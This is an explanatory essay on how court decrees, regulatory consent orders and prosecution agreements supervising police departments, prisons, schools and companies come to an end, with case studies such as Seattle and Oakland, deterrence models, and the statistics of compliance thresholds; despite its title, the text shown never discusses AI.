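# What happens after external oversight ends, and what this means for AI oversight

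## What external oversight is and how it ends

External oversight is supervision of an organisation by someone outside it, usually for a limited time and usually after the organisation has broken the law or been accused of breaking it. Police departments, prisons, banks, drug makers and technology companies have been supervised this way. The overseer is the court, prosecutor, regulator or evaluator that supervises the organisation and can decide whether to release it. An exit condition is whatever must be true before supervision ends. Most documented cases are American, and most involve one of three kinds of legal instrument.

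### The instruments

A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order and can enforce. If the supervised body breaks a decree, government lawyers can file a motion for contempt in the existing case, whereas a broken out-of-court settlement requires a new lawsuit for breach of contract, according to *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023), a chapter of the Justice Department's manual for its attorneys. A judge who finds contempt can impose fines, extend the oversight or, rarely, hand a police department to a receiver, a neutral outsider who runs it, according to a former monitor interviewed for infonews.ca's *How federal consent decrees have been used in police reform*. The supervised body pays, which for a police department means local taxpayers. *What Happens When Police Are Forced to Reform?* (Kelly, Childress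 and Rich, 2015) puts the expected cost of reform at more than $600 million across 13 departments.

A consent order is a settlement that a regulator issues as its own binding order, without a trial. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, a company signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The agency takes public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. After that, the company owes a civil penalty, set by a federal court, for each violation (FTC, 2025). FTC enforcement staff check compliance themselves and are the main readers of the company's reports, and the company pays for the changes the order demands. Some agencies use the terms differently. The Minnesota Department of Human Rights, for example, uses "consent order" and "consent decree" for the same court-enforced agreement.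 The distinction affects how oversight ends, because a judge must agree to end a court-enforced decree, while a regulator controls its own order.

Prosecutors have a third instrument, the deferred or non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which they hold back a criminal case while a company meets set conditions. In a deferred prosecution agreement they file charges and then suspend them, while in a non-prosecution agreement they file none. If the company breaches either kind of agreement, prosecutors can pursue the case. *Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009), testimony to Congress from the federal audit office, reviewed 57 such agreements. Twenty-six required the company to hire a monitor at its own expense, and 22 of those required the monitor to send prosecutors written reports. In one case a judge also received the reports. Where there was no monitor, prosecutors relied on other regulators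 or sometimes on the company's own certification of compliance. The figures are old and the sample was not random.

A monitor is an independent person or firm appointed to check compliance and report to the overseer. Under a decree, the monitor is an officer of the court, and the public can normally read the reports. Under a prosecutors' agreement, the company signs the monitor's contract and pays the fees, but prosecutors had the final say on the choice of monitor in nearly all the cases Larence examined. Either way, the monitor earns fees for as long as the work lasts, and critics told Kelly and colleagues that this gives monitors a reason to prolong it. The Justice Department's manual now recommends annual fee caps and terms of two or three years, renewable only by a judge.

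### One case from start to finish

Seattle's police department went through every stage. In March 2011 the Justice Department opened an investigation at the request of community groups, and that December it announced that officers engaged in a pattern of excessive force. It estimated that a fifth of officers' uses of force were unconstitutional. After negotiations, the Justice Department filed a lawsuit in July 2012 together with a settlement the city had already accepted. Judge James Robart approved the settlement only provisionally until the parties gave the monitor and the court a larger role, according to Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of Seattle*, a summary of the litigation.

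The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulation and Proposed Order for Modification and for Entry of Preliminary Approval* (2012) contains the revised terms. The monitor became an agent of the court and had to publish a report every six months. The city carried the burden of proof throughout. It had to reach "full and effective compliance", which the parties expected within five years, and then maintain it for at least two years. Only the court could end the decree.

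That part went almost to plan. The city rewrote its policies and retrained its officers, the monitor assessed the results area by area, and Robart found full compliance in January 2018, which began the two years that the city had to stay in compliance. Staying in compliance was much harder. In May 2019, Robart found the city partly out of compliance because a new police union contract had brought back a disciplinary arbitration system much like the old one. In May 2020, the parties asked Robart to end large parts of the decree. The city had withdrawn the request by the next month because officers had responded to the protests over George Floyd's killing with tactics that may have violated the decree.

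In September 2023 Robart ended the sections on crisis intervention, stops, bias and supervision, but kept those on crowd control and accountability. This is a staged exit, in which some parts are released while the rest stay under supervision. The remaining sections ended on 3 September 2025, thirteen years after the settlement. In its motion for release, the City of Seattle (2025) wrote that it had remained in compliance from 2018 until the protests, and did not mention the 2019 finding. A supervised body's account of its own compliance is worth checking against the court's record.

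### Five ways out

Supervision can end in any of these ways:

1. A sunset date passes. This is a date on which supervision ends unless someone acts to extend it. Larence describes a company whose billing system had overcharged a federal agency: prosecutors set its agreement at 27 months, long enough to install a new system and make sure it worked.
2. The overseer finds compliance. The usual standard is substantial compliance, which means that the organisation meets its main duties, though not perfectly. A federal judge released Oakland's police on this ground after 23 years, as AP's *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026) recounts.
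3. The overseer releases early by choice. Early termination is release before the agreed date or before the agreed conditions are met. In a near example from May 2025, the Justice Department abandoned decrees it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville while both still awaited a judge's approval.
4. A statute or regulation takes over the duties. Seattle came close to this when it created a permanent inspector general's office, which gradually took on the monitor's work.
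5. Someone sells, closes or transforms the supervised body. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a loose example, since it faced prosecution and not supervision: it collapsed after its conviction for destroying Enron records, and no firm remained to reform.

Only the second of these requires anyone to show that the organisation now behaves properly. A date can pass, an overseer can lose interest and a company can change hands while the original conduct continues. Sunset dates do give some information about the problem. Prosecutors in nine of the thirteen offices Larence visited based the length of an agreement on how long they thought the repair would take, but they made that forecast at the start. The FTC's orders commonly run for 20 years, a length that plainly has some other basis.

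Careful drafting can close some of the gaps. Seattle's settlement bound the city's successors, and the city promised that any new agency reviewing the police would act consistently with the settlement's terms. A regulator can also put a duty in a general rule instead of in individual orders. When an unfair or deceptive practice is widespread, the FTC can write a rule against it, and any company that knowingly breaks the rule owes penalties, even if it never signed an order.

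### What survives release

After oversight ends, a police department must still obey the Constitution, and a company must still obey the statutes it broke. Internal rules, staff and published data can also remain. When Seattle's decree ended, the city had a rewritten force policy, a board that reviews officers' use of force, public data dashboards and the inspector general. While the decree was still running, Robart had the inspector general carry out some of the monitor's assessments to see whether the office could do the job. That seems a sensible precaution, because it could reveal problems before the monitor left.

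How long the changes last is largely up to the organisation. Kelly and colleagues noted that local police no longer have to keep them once an agreement ends. In Washington, D.C., where the agreement ended in 2012, the police chief shrank the team of investigators that the reforms had created and merged it into internal affairs, saying that a team of 30 or 40 was no longer necessary. That decision was now the chief's to make, and it may well have been right, as reported use of force was falling steadily.

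When a decree ends, the monitor leaves and the monitor's reports stop. Less visibly, the government also loses a quick route to sanctions. While the decree is in force, the government can take a violation straight to a judge who knows the history. Afterwards it has to investigate again, establish a new pattern of violations, and negotiate or sue. This can take years, as it did in New Orleans. The Justice Department closed its first investigation there in 2004, based on the city's promise to reform itself. Investigators returned in 2010 after a series of police shootings, and the city came under a binding agreement only in 2013.

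Companies see a similar change when an FTC order ends. Under an order, the FTC needs to prove only a violation to obtain a penalty. Without one, and where no specific rule covers the conduct, it must prove that the company knew its conduct was unlawful and that the agency had already condemned such conduct in a written decision. Consent orders do not count as such decisions, so even the company's own expired order would not meet the second requirement. A re-entry trigger, an event fixed in advance that restores supervision after release, would preserve a shorter route to enforcement. Robart's final order in Seattle terminated the decree and directed the clerk to close the case.

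### Three questions that people confuse

People who ask whether oversight works may be asking whether conduct improved under supervision, whether the supervision caused the improvement, or whether the improvement lasted. Evidence on one of these questions is often weak evidence on the others.

Seattle reported a 60 per cent fall in serious uses of force between the 2011 investigation and the monitor's 2017 assessment, and told the court in a motion that it had sustained the reduction. But the figures in that motion show a fall of 42 per cent, from 1,230 serious incidents in the 28 months that the Justice Department originally examined to 710 between January 2023 and April 2025. Unless the counting methods differ, Seattle had lost some of its early improvement before oversight ended. Kelly and colleagues had usable data for ten departments, and use of force rose in five of them during and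 after the agreements.

Even a clear fall in the use of force would not show what caused it. Investigators tend to arrive after an unusually bad stretch, and such stretches often end by themselves. Seattle's officers also initiated nearly 20 per cent fewer encounters in 2012 than in 2010, which left fewer occasions for force regardless of training. Some outcomes have no baseline. The city conceded that nobody had tracked force against people in mental health crisis before the decree, so no direct comparison is possible.

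For years, the Justice Department did not measure the effects of its corporate agreements. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a later GAO report, urged it to start and suggested that completion of an agreement's terms could serve as a proxy for reform. The department then began an annual report to the Deputy Attorney General that counts how many agreements ended successfully and how many did not. These counts are useful, but a company can install every control an agreement requires without those controls preventing any offences.

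Whether improvement lasts is the hardest of the three to establish, because release usually removes the person who was collecting the data. Persistence is continued compliance after release, and reversion is a return to earlier conduct. Someone has to keep collecting data to tell them apart, but the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division told Kelly and colleagues in 2015 that the division usually did not evaluate departments after it had left.

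Departments' own published figures can be hard to interpret. In Pittsburgh, whose decree ended in 2005, officers used force 1,900 times that year and 2,727 times in 2013. Complaints of excessive force, however, fell from 126 in 2006 to 48 in 2014. The legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Pennsylvania branch called it backsliding, and experts suggested that residents might have given up on complaining. In Prince George's County, Maryland, reported force also rose after release while complaints fell. The police chief attributed the increase to a broader definition of force, a growing population and more honest reporting.

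## Why compliance might last or fade: the theory

Figures like Pittsburgh's are hard to interpret without a theory of what to expect when a monitor leaves. Economists and legal scholars have several, and disagree mainly about whether oversight changes the risk of getting caught, the cost of behaving well, the effort an organisation makes while someone is watching, or the balance of power inside it.

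### Deterrence

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People offend when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. Let Y be the gain from an offence, f the penalty in money terms and p the probability of punishment. The expected value of offending is then:

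p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here U converts money into satisfaction. If a person is indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf, so they comply when the expected penalty, pf, exceeds the gain.

Suppose an organisation would gain 10 by violating a rule and would pay a penalty of 50 if caught. A monitor detects 40 per cent of violations, so the expected penalty is 20 and the organisation complies. After the monitoring ends, ordinary enforcement detects only 10 per cent. The expected penalty falls to 5, and the organisation goes back to violating the rule, even though its knowledge and motives are the same as before.

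Compliance lasts if supervision has also reduced the gain from violating, say from 10 to 4, because the expected penalty of 5 now exceeds the gain. Becker's model allows for this, because better legal opportunities or a greater willingness to obey the law also reduce offending. But even with a gain of 4, compliance still fails once detection drops below 8 per cent.

Authorities could try to make up for lost detection with a bigger penalty. At 10 per cent detection, a penalty of 100 would just match the original gain of 10. Becker showed that raising the penalty works less well on people who like risk, since the chance of punishment affects them more than its size. The estimates he cited, from state data on seven felonies, usually found that the chance of punishment had the larger effect, but they are better evidence about burglars and car thieves than about banks. A fine also deters poorly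 when it exceeds the company's assets, as Arlen and Kahan note in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*.

A bigger difficulty is that the simple model predicts too little compliance. *Regulatory Dealing* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and imposes penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still comply a significant part of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups, inspects one group more heavily and fines it more severely, and moves firms between the groups according to their record. A firm that violates therefore risks both a fine and time in the more heavily inspected group.

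After release, the prospect of going back under supervision adds to the penalty for a violation. Suppose a return would cost the organisation in the example a further 60 in fees and disruption. A violation would then risk 110 in total, and even with a 10 per cent chance of detection the expected cost would be 11, just above the gain of 10. A re-entry trigger could therefore keep an organisation compliant with no monitor present. But the threat has to be credible, and an organisation will discount it heavily if it knows a new case would take years, as it did in New Orleans.

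Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, with participants moving between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and the researchers could explain the difference by assuming that people calculate imperfectly. Real organisations may likewise take time to notice that the risk has fallen.

### Learning and sunk investment

Supervision can reduce what an organisation gains by breaking the rules, because much of the cost of compliance comes early. The organisation has to write policies, train staff, buy data systems and hire people to run them. Suppose compliance costs 10 a year while the organisation sets this up and 4 a year afterwards. Before the work starts, ignoring the rules saves 10 a year. Once the system exists, ignoring them saves only 4, because the organisation cannot recover what it has already spent.

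For *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, Ford and Hess interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants about how changes in compliance take hold. Having a monitor forces a company to spend money on compliance and sometimes to create the post of chief compliance officer. It also gives that officer some leverage. One officer had the monitor include the officer's own recommendations in its report, which more or less obliged management and the board to accept them. The officer presumably loses that influence when the monitor leaves.

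Compliance might last longer if it becomes a habit. One monitor hoped that employees who behaved well because there was a "cop on the beat" would develop norms that outlasted the monitorship. Other monitors thought reforms would last only if the company had worked them out for itself. The idea that norms sustain compliance has some support outside economics. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe research that attributes unexpectedly high compliance to social norms and corporate culture, whereas economists attribute it to repeated dealings between firm and regulator.

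Systems and habits don't maintain themselves. Trained people leave, software ages, and managers turn to the next problem. One of Ford and Hess's interviewees called the "loss of momentum" after a crisis the greatest obstacle to change. In the worked example, suppose neglect raises the gain from violating by 0.5 a year, starting from 4. After one year the gain is 4.5, still below the expected penalty of 5, so anyone who checked then would find compliance and report it as lasting. The gain reaches the penalty after two years and exceeds it from then on.

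To slow this down, Ford and Hess recommend building the changes into the company's structure. They would make the compliance officer part of senior management, give the board control over the officer's pay and dismissal, and have the officer report to a board committee. A chief executive could still undo these changes, but not without others noticing.

### Compliance staged for release

An organisation may also aim its effort at passing the exit test. If another year of supervision would cost it 60, it should be willing to spend almost that much to pass, far more than the 10 it would save by violating. It no longer has that incentive once it passes.

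*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposes a scheme in which the regulator moves firms into a heavily inspected group at random and releases a firm only when an inspection finds it in compliance. The scheme requires fewer inspections than Harrington's. But because selection is random, a firm's conduct after it leaves the group doesn't affect its chance of being sent back. The firm therefore has a strong reason to comply until it passes an inspection, but the threat of return gives it no reason to continue.

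Exit tests also direct effort towards whatever they measure. *Destabilization Rights* (Sabel and Simon, 2004), a study of lawsuits to reform public institutions, describes this effect in Texas schools after litigation over school funding. An early state test rewarded rote learning, so some teachers taught pupils that area is "about multiplication" and perimeter is "about addition". Pupils could score higher without much understanding of either. Teachers and officials later redesigned the test around concepts, and preparing for it came closer to teaching the subject. Overseers should therefore expect to revise the measure, and should probably keep some checks that the organisation cannot rehearse. A long test also helps, because pretending to comply for years may take as much effort as reform. Seattle, for example, had to stay in compliance for two years.

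A company can pass an exit review with a serious problem unresolved, as the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb did. Its agreement with prosecutors ended on schedule in June 2007, although its chief executive had lost his job the previous year over further wrongdoing. The monitor's report praised an "outstanding global compliance program". That September the company agreed to pay more than $515 million to settle allegations of illegal drug marketing and pricing, and some of the conduct had taken place during the monitorship. According to Ford and Hess, prosecutors accepted the new settlement partly because of the monitor's account of how much the compliance programme had improved. This doesn't prove that the company was pretending to comply, because the monitor may have been examining the wrong things. Conduct that began before release also cannot show that the company relapsed afterwards.

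### Who decides, and who pays

The deterrence example treats an organisation as a single decision-maker. In a large company, managers make the decisions and shareholders pay most of the fine. A manager who owns 1 per cent of the shares loses 0.5 when the company is fined 50. If a monitor detects 40 per cent of violations, the manager's expected loss on the shares is only 0.2, so a bonus of 1 makes the violation attractive unless the manager also fears dismissal or prosecution. Police departments have a similar problem because local taxpayers bear the cost.

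Arlen and Kahan call this problem "policing agency costs", meaning that managers benefit personally from tolerating wrongdoing or from weak internal controls. They suggest Volkswagen as an example, where engineers installed devices that reduced emissions only during official tests. Top managers may have cared more about running the world's largest carmaker than about controls that would have exposed the cheating.

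Arlen and Kahan argue that prosecutors should order changes to a company's governance only when managers' private interests caused the failure and will probably persist. In other cases they prefer fines and general rules, because general rules also reach companies that nobody has caught. Where an order is justified, they say it should give managers specific duties for which others can hold them responsible, or move authority to people without the same interest, such as outside directors or a monitor. They doubt prosecutors needed to impose such requirements on the coal company Massey Energy after an explosion at one of its mines, because another company had since bought Massey and Massey's chief executive had left.

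Arlen and Kahan write about when to start oversight, but their argument also applies to when to end it. If new owners or managers have removed the original incentive, compliance should last even if the monitor achieved little. If the same managers keep the same bonuses and regain control of compliance when oversight ends, compliance should fade. These predictions are theoretical and need to be tested against data on what companies did after oversight ended.

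Ford and Hess are more worried about the monitors. In their account, the company wants a review just rigorous enough to satisfy the government, the prosecutor wants to close the case, and the monitor wants to protect their own reputation and perhaps win the next appointment. Many monitors are former prosecutors, who know how to check policies and procedures. One told Ford and Hess that it was hard to know what "corporate culture" meant. A monitor can easily confirm that a company has a hotline for reporting misconduct, but the hotline's existence doesn't show whether employees trust it. One lawyer who later became a monitor thought a rarely used hotline was a sign of good culture, while the compliance consultants Ford and Hess interviewed considered hotline use a poor indicator either way.

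If they are right, a company may keep its policies and committees after release even though its conduct has reverted or never improved. They interviewed only a small sample and had almost no access to monitors' reports, so they cannot say how common this is. Researchers could test one difference they identify. Several civil regulators pass monitors' reports to their own examiners, who use them to plan later inspections, while prosecutors have no comparable staff. Compliance should therefore last better at a brokerage, which regulators continue to examine, than at an ordinary listed company.

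Sabel and Simon are more optimistic, though about public bodies. They argue that people have "destabilization rights" to ask a court to unsettle an institution that fails minimum standards and is largely immune to political correction. In the cases they favour, the parties negotiate provisional rules, measure the results and revise the rules in response, rather than having the court dictate detailed ones.

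The court's finding of liability helps compliance last because the old arrangements stop being the default. Officials have to justify their practices, and some discover that they can't. The California Highway Patrol agreed to stop asking drivers to consent to searches without probable cause after learning, during settlement talks, that the practice produced almost no evidence or arrests. An agency that knows this has little reason to resume the practice when oversight ends. Litigation can also create new supporters of reform. When a lawsuit over New York's Willowbrook institution moved disabled residents into group homes, the non-profits that wanted to run the homes and the property interests that wanted to develop them both backed the change.

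This theory relies on continuing measurement and comparison, yet the main reward a court can offer for good performance is to end the decree. Sabel and Simon also found that most decrees made information available to the parties but not to the public, so the data could easily disappear when the decree ended. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) describes a further move towards "framework" decrees, which aim to make performance visible and involve the people affected. That should help compliance last if publication continues after the decree. Sabel and Simon call their optimism cautious and based on casual observation.

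### Four patterns to look for

These theories imply four patterns over time. The table gives invented compliance scores out of 100 for organisations that all scored 50 before oversight.

| Pattern | Two years before release | At release | One year after | Five years after | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step back | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | Only the risk of detection had changed |
| Slow decay | 80 | 80 | 76 | 60 | The organisation learned, then neglected upkeep |
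| Persistence | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Costs, incentives or control changed for good |
| Peak before exit | 65 | 90 | 50 | 50 | The organisation staged its compliance |

A study that compares only the year of release with the year after would find a drop in both the step back and the peak. To tell them apart, researchers need data from well before release. They could also compare types of exit, because an organisation whose supervision ends on a fixed date, without a test, has little reason to improve its behaviour temporarily before release. Slow decay and persistence look almost the same after one year, so telling those apart takes a long follow-up. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, for instance, tracked companies' recorded violations after their monitors left. Even a true step back may look gradual if organisations adjust as slowly as the participants in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment.

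The number of recorded violations also depends on who is looking, which is a more serious flaw. Suppose an organisation commits 100 violations a year under a monitor who detects 40 per cent of them, and 200 a year after release, when outsiders detect 10 per cent. Recorded violations fall from 40 to 20 while actual violations double. Researchers need at least one measure that does not depend on the monitor, such as anonymous employee surveys that companies can run before and after release.

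## Exit tests in court decrees

A court that has issued a decree can also end it, usually after one side files a motion under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule allows release on three grounds: the defendant has satisfied the judgment, a court has overturned an earlier judgment on which the current one is based, or continued enforcement is "no longer equitable". Most disputes concern the third ground, whose wording gives judges little guidance. The Supreme Court has interpreted it in cases about schools, a jail and a health programme, and Congress has written a separate test for prisons.

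### When a decree has done its job

The strictest test came from a 1932 case about meatpacking companies that had agreed never to enter the grocery trade, then spent a decade trying to undermine the agreement. The Supreme Court refused to release them without a clear showing of "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. In *Board of Ed. of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), five justices rejected that test for school desegregation. The majority reasoned that courts had always intended their supervision of local schools to be temporary, so a school board should be released once it complies with the Constitution and is unlikely to return to its former ways. The board must show that it complied with the decree in good faith and removed the vestiges of segregation "to the extent practicable". The judge must look at teachers, transport, buildings and activities as well as where pupils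 go to school.

The phrase "unlikely to return" calls for a forecast, and the trial judge in Oklahoma City had already made one. In 1977, five years after imposing a busing plan, he closed the case and wrote that he did not foresee the board dismantling the plan. In 1985 the board went back to neighbourhood schools for its youngest pupils, saying it wanted to spare young Black children ever longer bus journeys. Under the new plan, 33 of the city's 64 elementary schools were either more than 90 per cent Black or more than 90 per cent non-Black. The two sides argued for years about whether the 1977 order had ended the decree or only the judge's active supervision. The justices held that it had not ended the decree, and that both sides deserve a precise statement when a decree does end.

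Justice Thurgood Marshall and two colleagues dissented. They agreed that a decree should end when it has achieved its purposes, but thought it had not achieved them if one-race schools were returning and the board could feasibly prevent this. The majority's test was mainly about the board's conduct, whereas Marshall wanted to test the condition of the schools. The trial court ended the decree again. The families appealed, and the appeals court upheld the decision in an opinion by Logan.

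A year later, *Freeman v. Pitts* (Kennedy, 1992) held that a judge may end supervision in the areas where a school district has complied and concentrate on the rest. The trial judge had found the school system in DeKalb County, Georgia, compliant on pupil assignment, transport, buildings and activities, but not on staffing or the quality of education. Before releasing an area, the judge should ask whether the district has fully complied there, and whether keeping control of it would help to fix the others. The district must also have shown good-faith commitment to the whole decree, including the parts still under supervision. The trial judge's finding that DeKalb had not acted in bad faith might not be enough to show this.

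The district also had to prove that any remaining racial imbalance did not stem from its old violation. Kennedy expected this to become easier over time, as families moved and the link to the original policy weakened. A district can therefore become easier to release without doing anything further, because a court may remedy only the violation it found. Education Week (1996) reported that DeKalb won full release in June 1996.

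### When circumstances change

A decree can also stop fitting the problem. In 1979 officials in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, agreed to replace a jail built in 1848 with a new one containing 309 single cells. Planners expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose, and construction had not started by 1984. A judge approved a larger jail. In 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, but the judge refused. He wrote that single cells were perhaps the most important thing the prisoners had sought.

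In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court sent the case back with a two-step test. The party seeking to change the decree must first prove that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The judge then considers whether the proposed change suits the new circumstances. New facts can justify a change if they make compliance substantially more onerous, make the decree unworkable or make enforcement harmful to the public, but mere inconvenience is not enough. A party that expected the new circumstances when it signed the decree faces a much heavier burden. The planners' mistaken forecast helped the sheriff because it suggested that nobody had expected more prisoners. An overseer who expects a particular change would do well to write it into the decree.

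Texas officials signed a decree about health checks for children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The statute required states to provide these checks in general terms. The decree ran to about 80 pages, covered more than a million children, and included details such as telephone lines with advisers to help families arrange transport. When families complained of violations, the officials argued that a court could enforce the decree only where they had also broken the statute. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), holding that a court should enforce the decree as written unless the state establishes a reason to modify it. But the Court added that control must return to the state promptly once it has achieved the decree's aims. Texas relied on that ruling to seek release from the decree, and the trial judge refused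 after an eight-day hearing, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Frazar v. Hawkins*.

In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court gave states a much better argument for ending court oversight. A federal judge had found in 2000 that Arizona's extra funding for pupils learning English in Nogales was arbitrary. The state missed deadlines, incurred more than $20 million in fines and passed a new funding law that the court found inadequate. Meanwhile, Nogales cut class sizes and recruited better teachers, and Arizona changed its teaching method. The majority held that the lower courts should have asked whether Arizona was still violating the federal statute, not only whether its funding satisfied the original order. If the state had put a "durable remedy" in place by any means, continued enforcement was improper. The party seeking release still bears the burden of proof,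 but if it meets that burden, a judge who refuses relief abuses their discretion.

Under this approach, a defendant can leave a decree without having kept all of its promises. Decrees often require more than the law does because the parties bargain over them, and the majority distrusted some of those bargains. It noted that officials may be happy to lose a case if the decree then secures money that the legislature would not vote for, or binds the officials' successors. This is a real problem in public bodies, but decrees often include detailed promises because general duties are hard to check. The majority also set no period for judging whether a remedy was durable.

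Kelley's *Saving 60(b)(5)* describes confusion in the lower courts over whether the Arizona ruling covers consent decrees and what counts as a decree's objective. In a case about Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which had spent 15 years under a decree, the appeals judge Kethledge insisted that the decree could last only while it continued to remedy a violation of federal law. Tennessee won its release. Its decree, like the Texas one, concerned health checks for children, but Tennessee had persuaded the trial judge that it was complying.

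### Prisons and the two-year rule

Congress made it much easier for prisons to end court decrees when it passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. *Appropriate remedies with respect to prison conditions*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Act's terms, lets either side ask to end a decree two years after the court approved it, and again one year after each refusal. The decree then ends unless the judge finds in writing that it is still necessary to correct a "current and ongoing" violation of a federal right, goes no further than necessary and is the least intrusive remedy. If the judge hasn't ruled by the thirtieth day after the motion, the decree is suspended, though the judge can postpone the suspension until the ninetieth day at the latest for good cause.

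Unlike the test for schools, this one does not require a judge to predict what will happen after oversight ends. A prison that provides decent medical care only because a court is watching has no current violation, so it passes. A judge applying the Act strictly would have trouble preventing any later decline in care. Congress tightened the wording in 1997 by replacing "current or ongoing" with "current and ongoing".

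The Act also leaves unclear who must prove whether violations are continuing, and appeals courts disagree, as Alito (2025) explains in *Hutson v. United States*. The First Circuit requires prisoners to show that violations persist, while the Ninth Circuit requires whoever wants to end the decree to show that the violations have stopped. The Fifth Circuit considered both positions in a Texas case and, by Alito's account, put the burden on the party defending the decree.

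Alito was objecting to his colleagues' refusal to hear a case from New Orleans. A judge had ordered the city in 2019 to build a jail facility for inmates with mental health needs, although the Act gives courts no authority to order prison construction. Four years later the sheriff asked to end the order, and the lower courts refused because the motion gave them no basis for granting it. Alito thought this wrongly put the burden on the sheriff. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is thin. On the same sparse record, a prison decree would probably end in Massachusetts, in the First Circuit, but survive in California, in the Ninth.

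### How police decrees measure compliance

Police decrees usually contain their own exit test, and disputes over exit are mostly about measurement. The city normally has to prove that it has met the test. New Orleans, like Seattle, had to sustain "full and effective compliance" for two years, but its decree allowed two ways to do this. The city could comply with all the material requirements, or it could use outcome measures to show sustained improvement in constitutional policing. The second option helps a department that has improved by means other than those the decree requires.

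Many decrees also excuse technical violations and temporary lapses in an otherwise good record, but do not count a brief spell of compliance in a bad record. Monitors commonly check first that the department has written the required policy, then that it has trained its officers, and finally that officers follow the policy in practice. For the last check, monitors often set a minimum compliance rate, and Albuquerque's monitor used 95 per cent.

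### Oakland

Oakland, California, had the longest police oversight in American history. In 2000 a rookie officer reported abuses by a group of colleagues known as the Riders. Prosecutors charged four officers with offences including planting evidence, false arrest and assault. Three were acquitted and the fourth fled. The city settled a lawsuit involving 119 people for $11 million, and in 2003 it agreed to reforms overseen by a monitor and a federal judge. The agreement was supposed to last about five years.

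Court oversight of the Oakland police lasted 23 years, during which the department had 16 chiefs. In 2022 Judge William Orrick began what he intended to be the final year of supervision. In 2023 the city fired its police chief after an investigation concluded that he had covered up officers' misconduct, and Orrick extended the oversight.

In May 2026 the monitor, Robert Warshaw, reported that the department had for the first time complied with all 51 required tasks. By September, Warshaw found that it was again completing less than the required 85 per cent of its investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. Some civil rights organisations asked Orrick to wait at least another year. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out the shortfall but did not oppose release, and the police chief said that many of the late cases were complex shootings by officers. Orrick ended the oversight on 29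 September and said the court should "get out of the way", AP reported.

Under a rule like Seattle's, four months of compliance would have been far too short. Orrick could reasonably reply that he had watched the department for years and that missing one target out of 51 is consistent with substantial compliance. The target also measures only speed, so a department can meet it by closing hard cases too early or miss it by investigating a shooting properly.

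### What an 85 per cent threshold does

A small number of cases makes a slip like Oakland's even harder to interpret. Suppose a department finishes 88 per cent of investigations on time over the long run, so that it is genuinely better than an 85 per cent standard. Each quarter the monitor checks 20 cases. The department passes if at least 17 are on time, which means no more than three late ones. If each case has an independent 12 per cent chance of being late, the probability of passing is the sum of the chances of zero, one, two and three late cases:

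0.078 + 0.212 + 0.274 + 0.224 = 0.788, or about 79 per cent

The department therefore fails about one check in five through bad luck. If the decree requires it to pass eight quarters in a row, its chance of doing so at the first attempt is 0.79 to the eighth power, or about 15 per cent. On average it would need about 27 quarters, nearly seven years, to achieve such a run.

The monitor could instead combine all 160 cases from the eight quarters and apply the 85 per cent test once. The table compares the two methods for departments with different true rates.

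| True on-time rate | Passes one quarter | Passes eight quarters running | Passes one test of all 160 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | Under 0.1% | About 7% |
| 88% | 79% | 15% | About 90% |
| 95% | 98% | 88% | Over 99% |

Under eight separate tests, a bad department almost never gets released, but a fairly good one also stays under oversight for years. To pass them all, a department in effect needs a rate well above 85 per cent, which the parties may not have intended. The single test separates the 80 per cent department from the 88 per cent one much better. But a department with seven strong quarters can pass it despite a collapse in the eighth, so an overseer might also set a lower minimum for each quarter.

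The same arithmetic limits what a judge can infer from one failed check. A department that finishes 80 per cent of its cases on time in the long run will fail 59 per cent of the time, and one that finishes 88 per cent will fail 21 per cent of the time, so a failure is less than three times as likely from the worse department. A failure should make a judge more suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the department is the worse one. Late cases also tend to cluster, because one complicated shooting can delay the investigations of several officers, and this makes a single quarter even less informative. Oakland's September result could have been chance, or the first sign that the department was relaxing after a special effort to pass in May. Only later figures could distinguish the two.

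### Exit through regulations, and exit that can be reversed

The Flores settlement, which is unrelated to the Arizona case, governs how the US government treats children in immigration custody. The government signed it in 1997, after more than a decade of litigation, and agreed, among other things, to release children without unnecessary delay and to hold the rest in licensed facilities. Since a 2001 amendment, the settlement ends 45 days after the government publishes final regulations that put its terms into effect, without anyone having to show that children are treated better.

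The supervised body also writes the regulations. In 2019 the government published regulations that would have let it detain families for longer, but Judge Dolly Gee found them inconsistent with the settlement and kept the settlement in force. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit accepted most of the rules for children who arrive alone but agreed that the settlement could not end. In 2024 the health department, which shelters unaccompanied children, issued new regulations, and Gee released it from most of its obligations. The immigration agencies remained bound, and in August 2025 she refused a government request to end the rest of the settlement. Exit through regulations works only if someone checks the new rules against the settlement. Even then, a later administration can try to rewrite the regulations without the court's permission.

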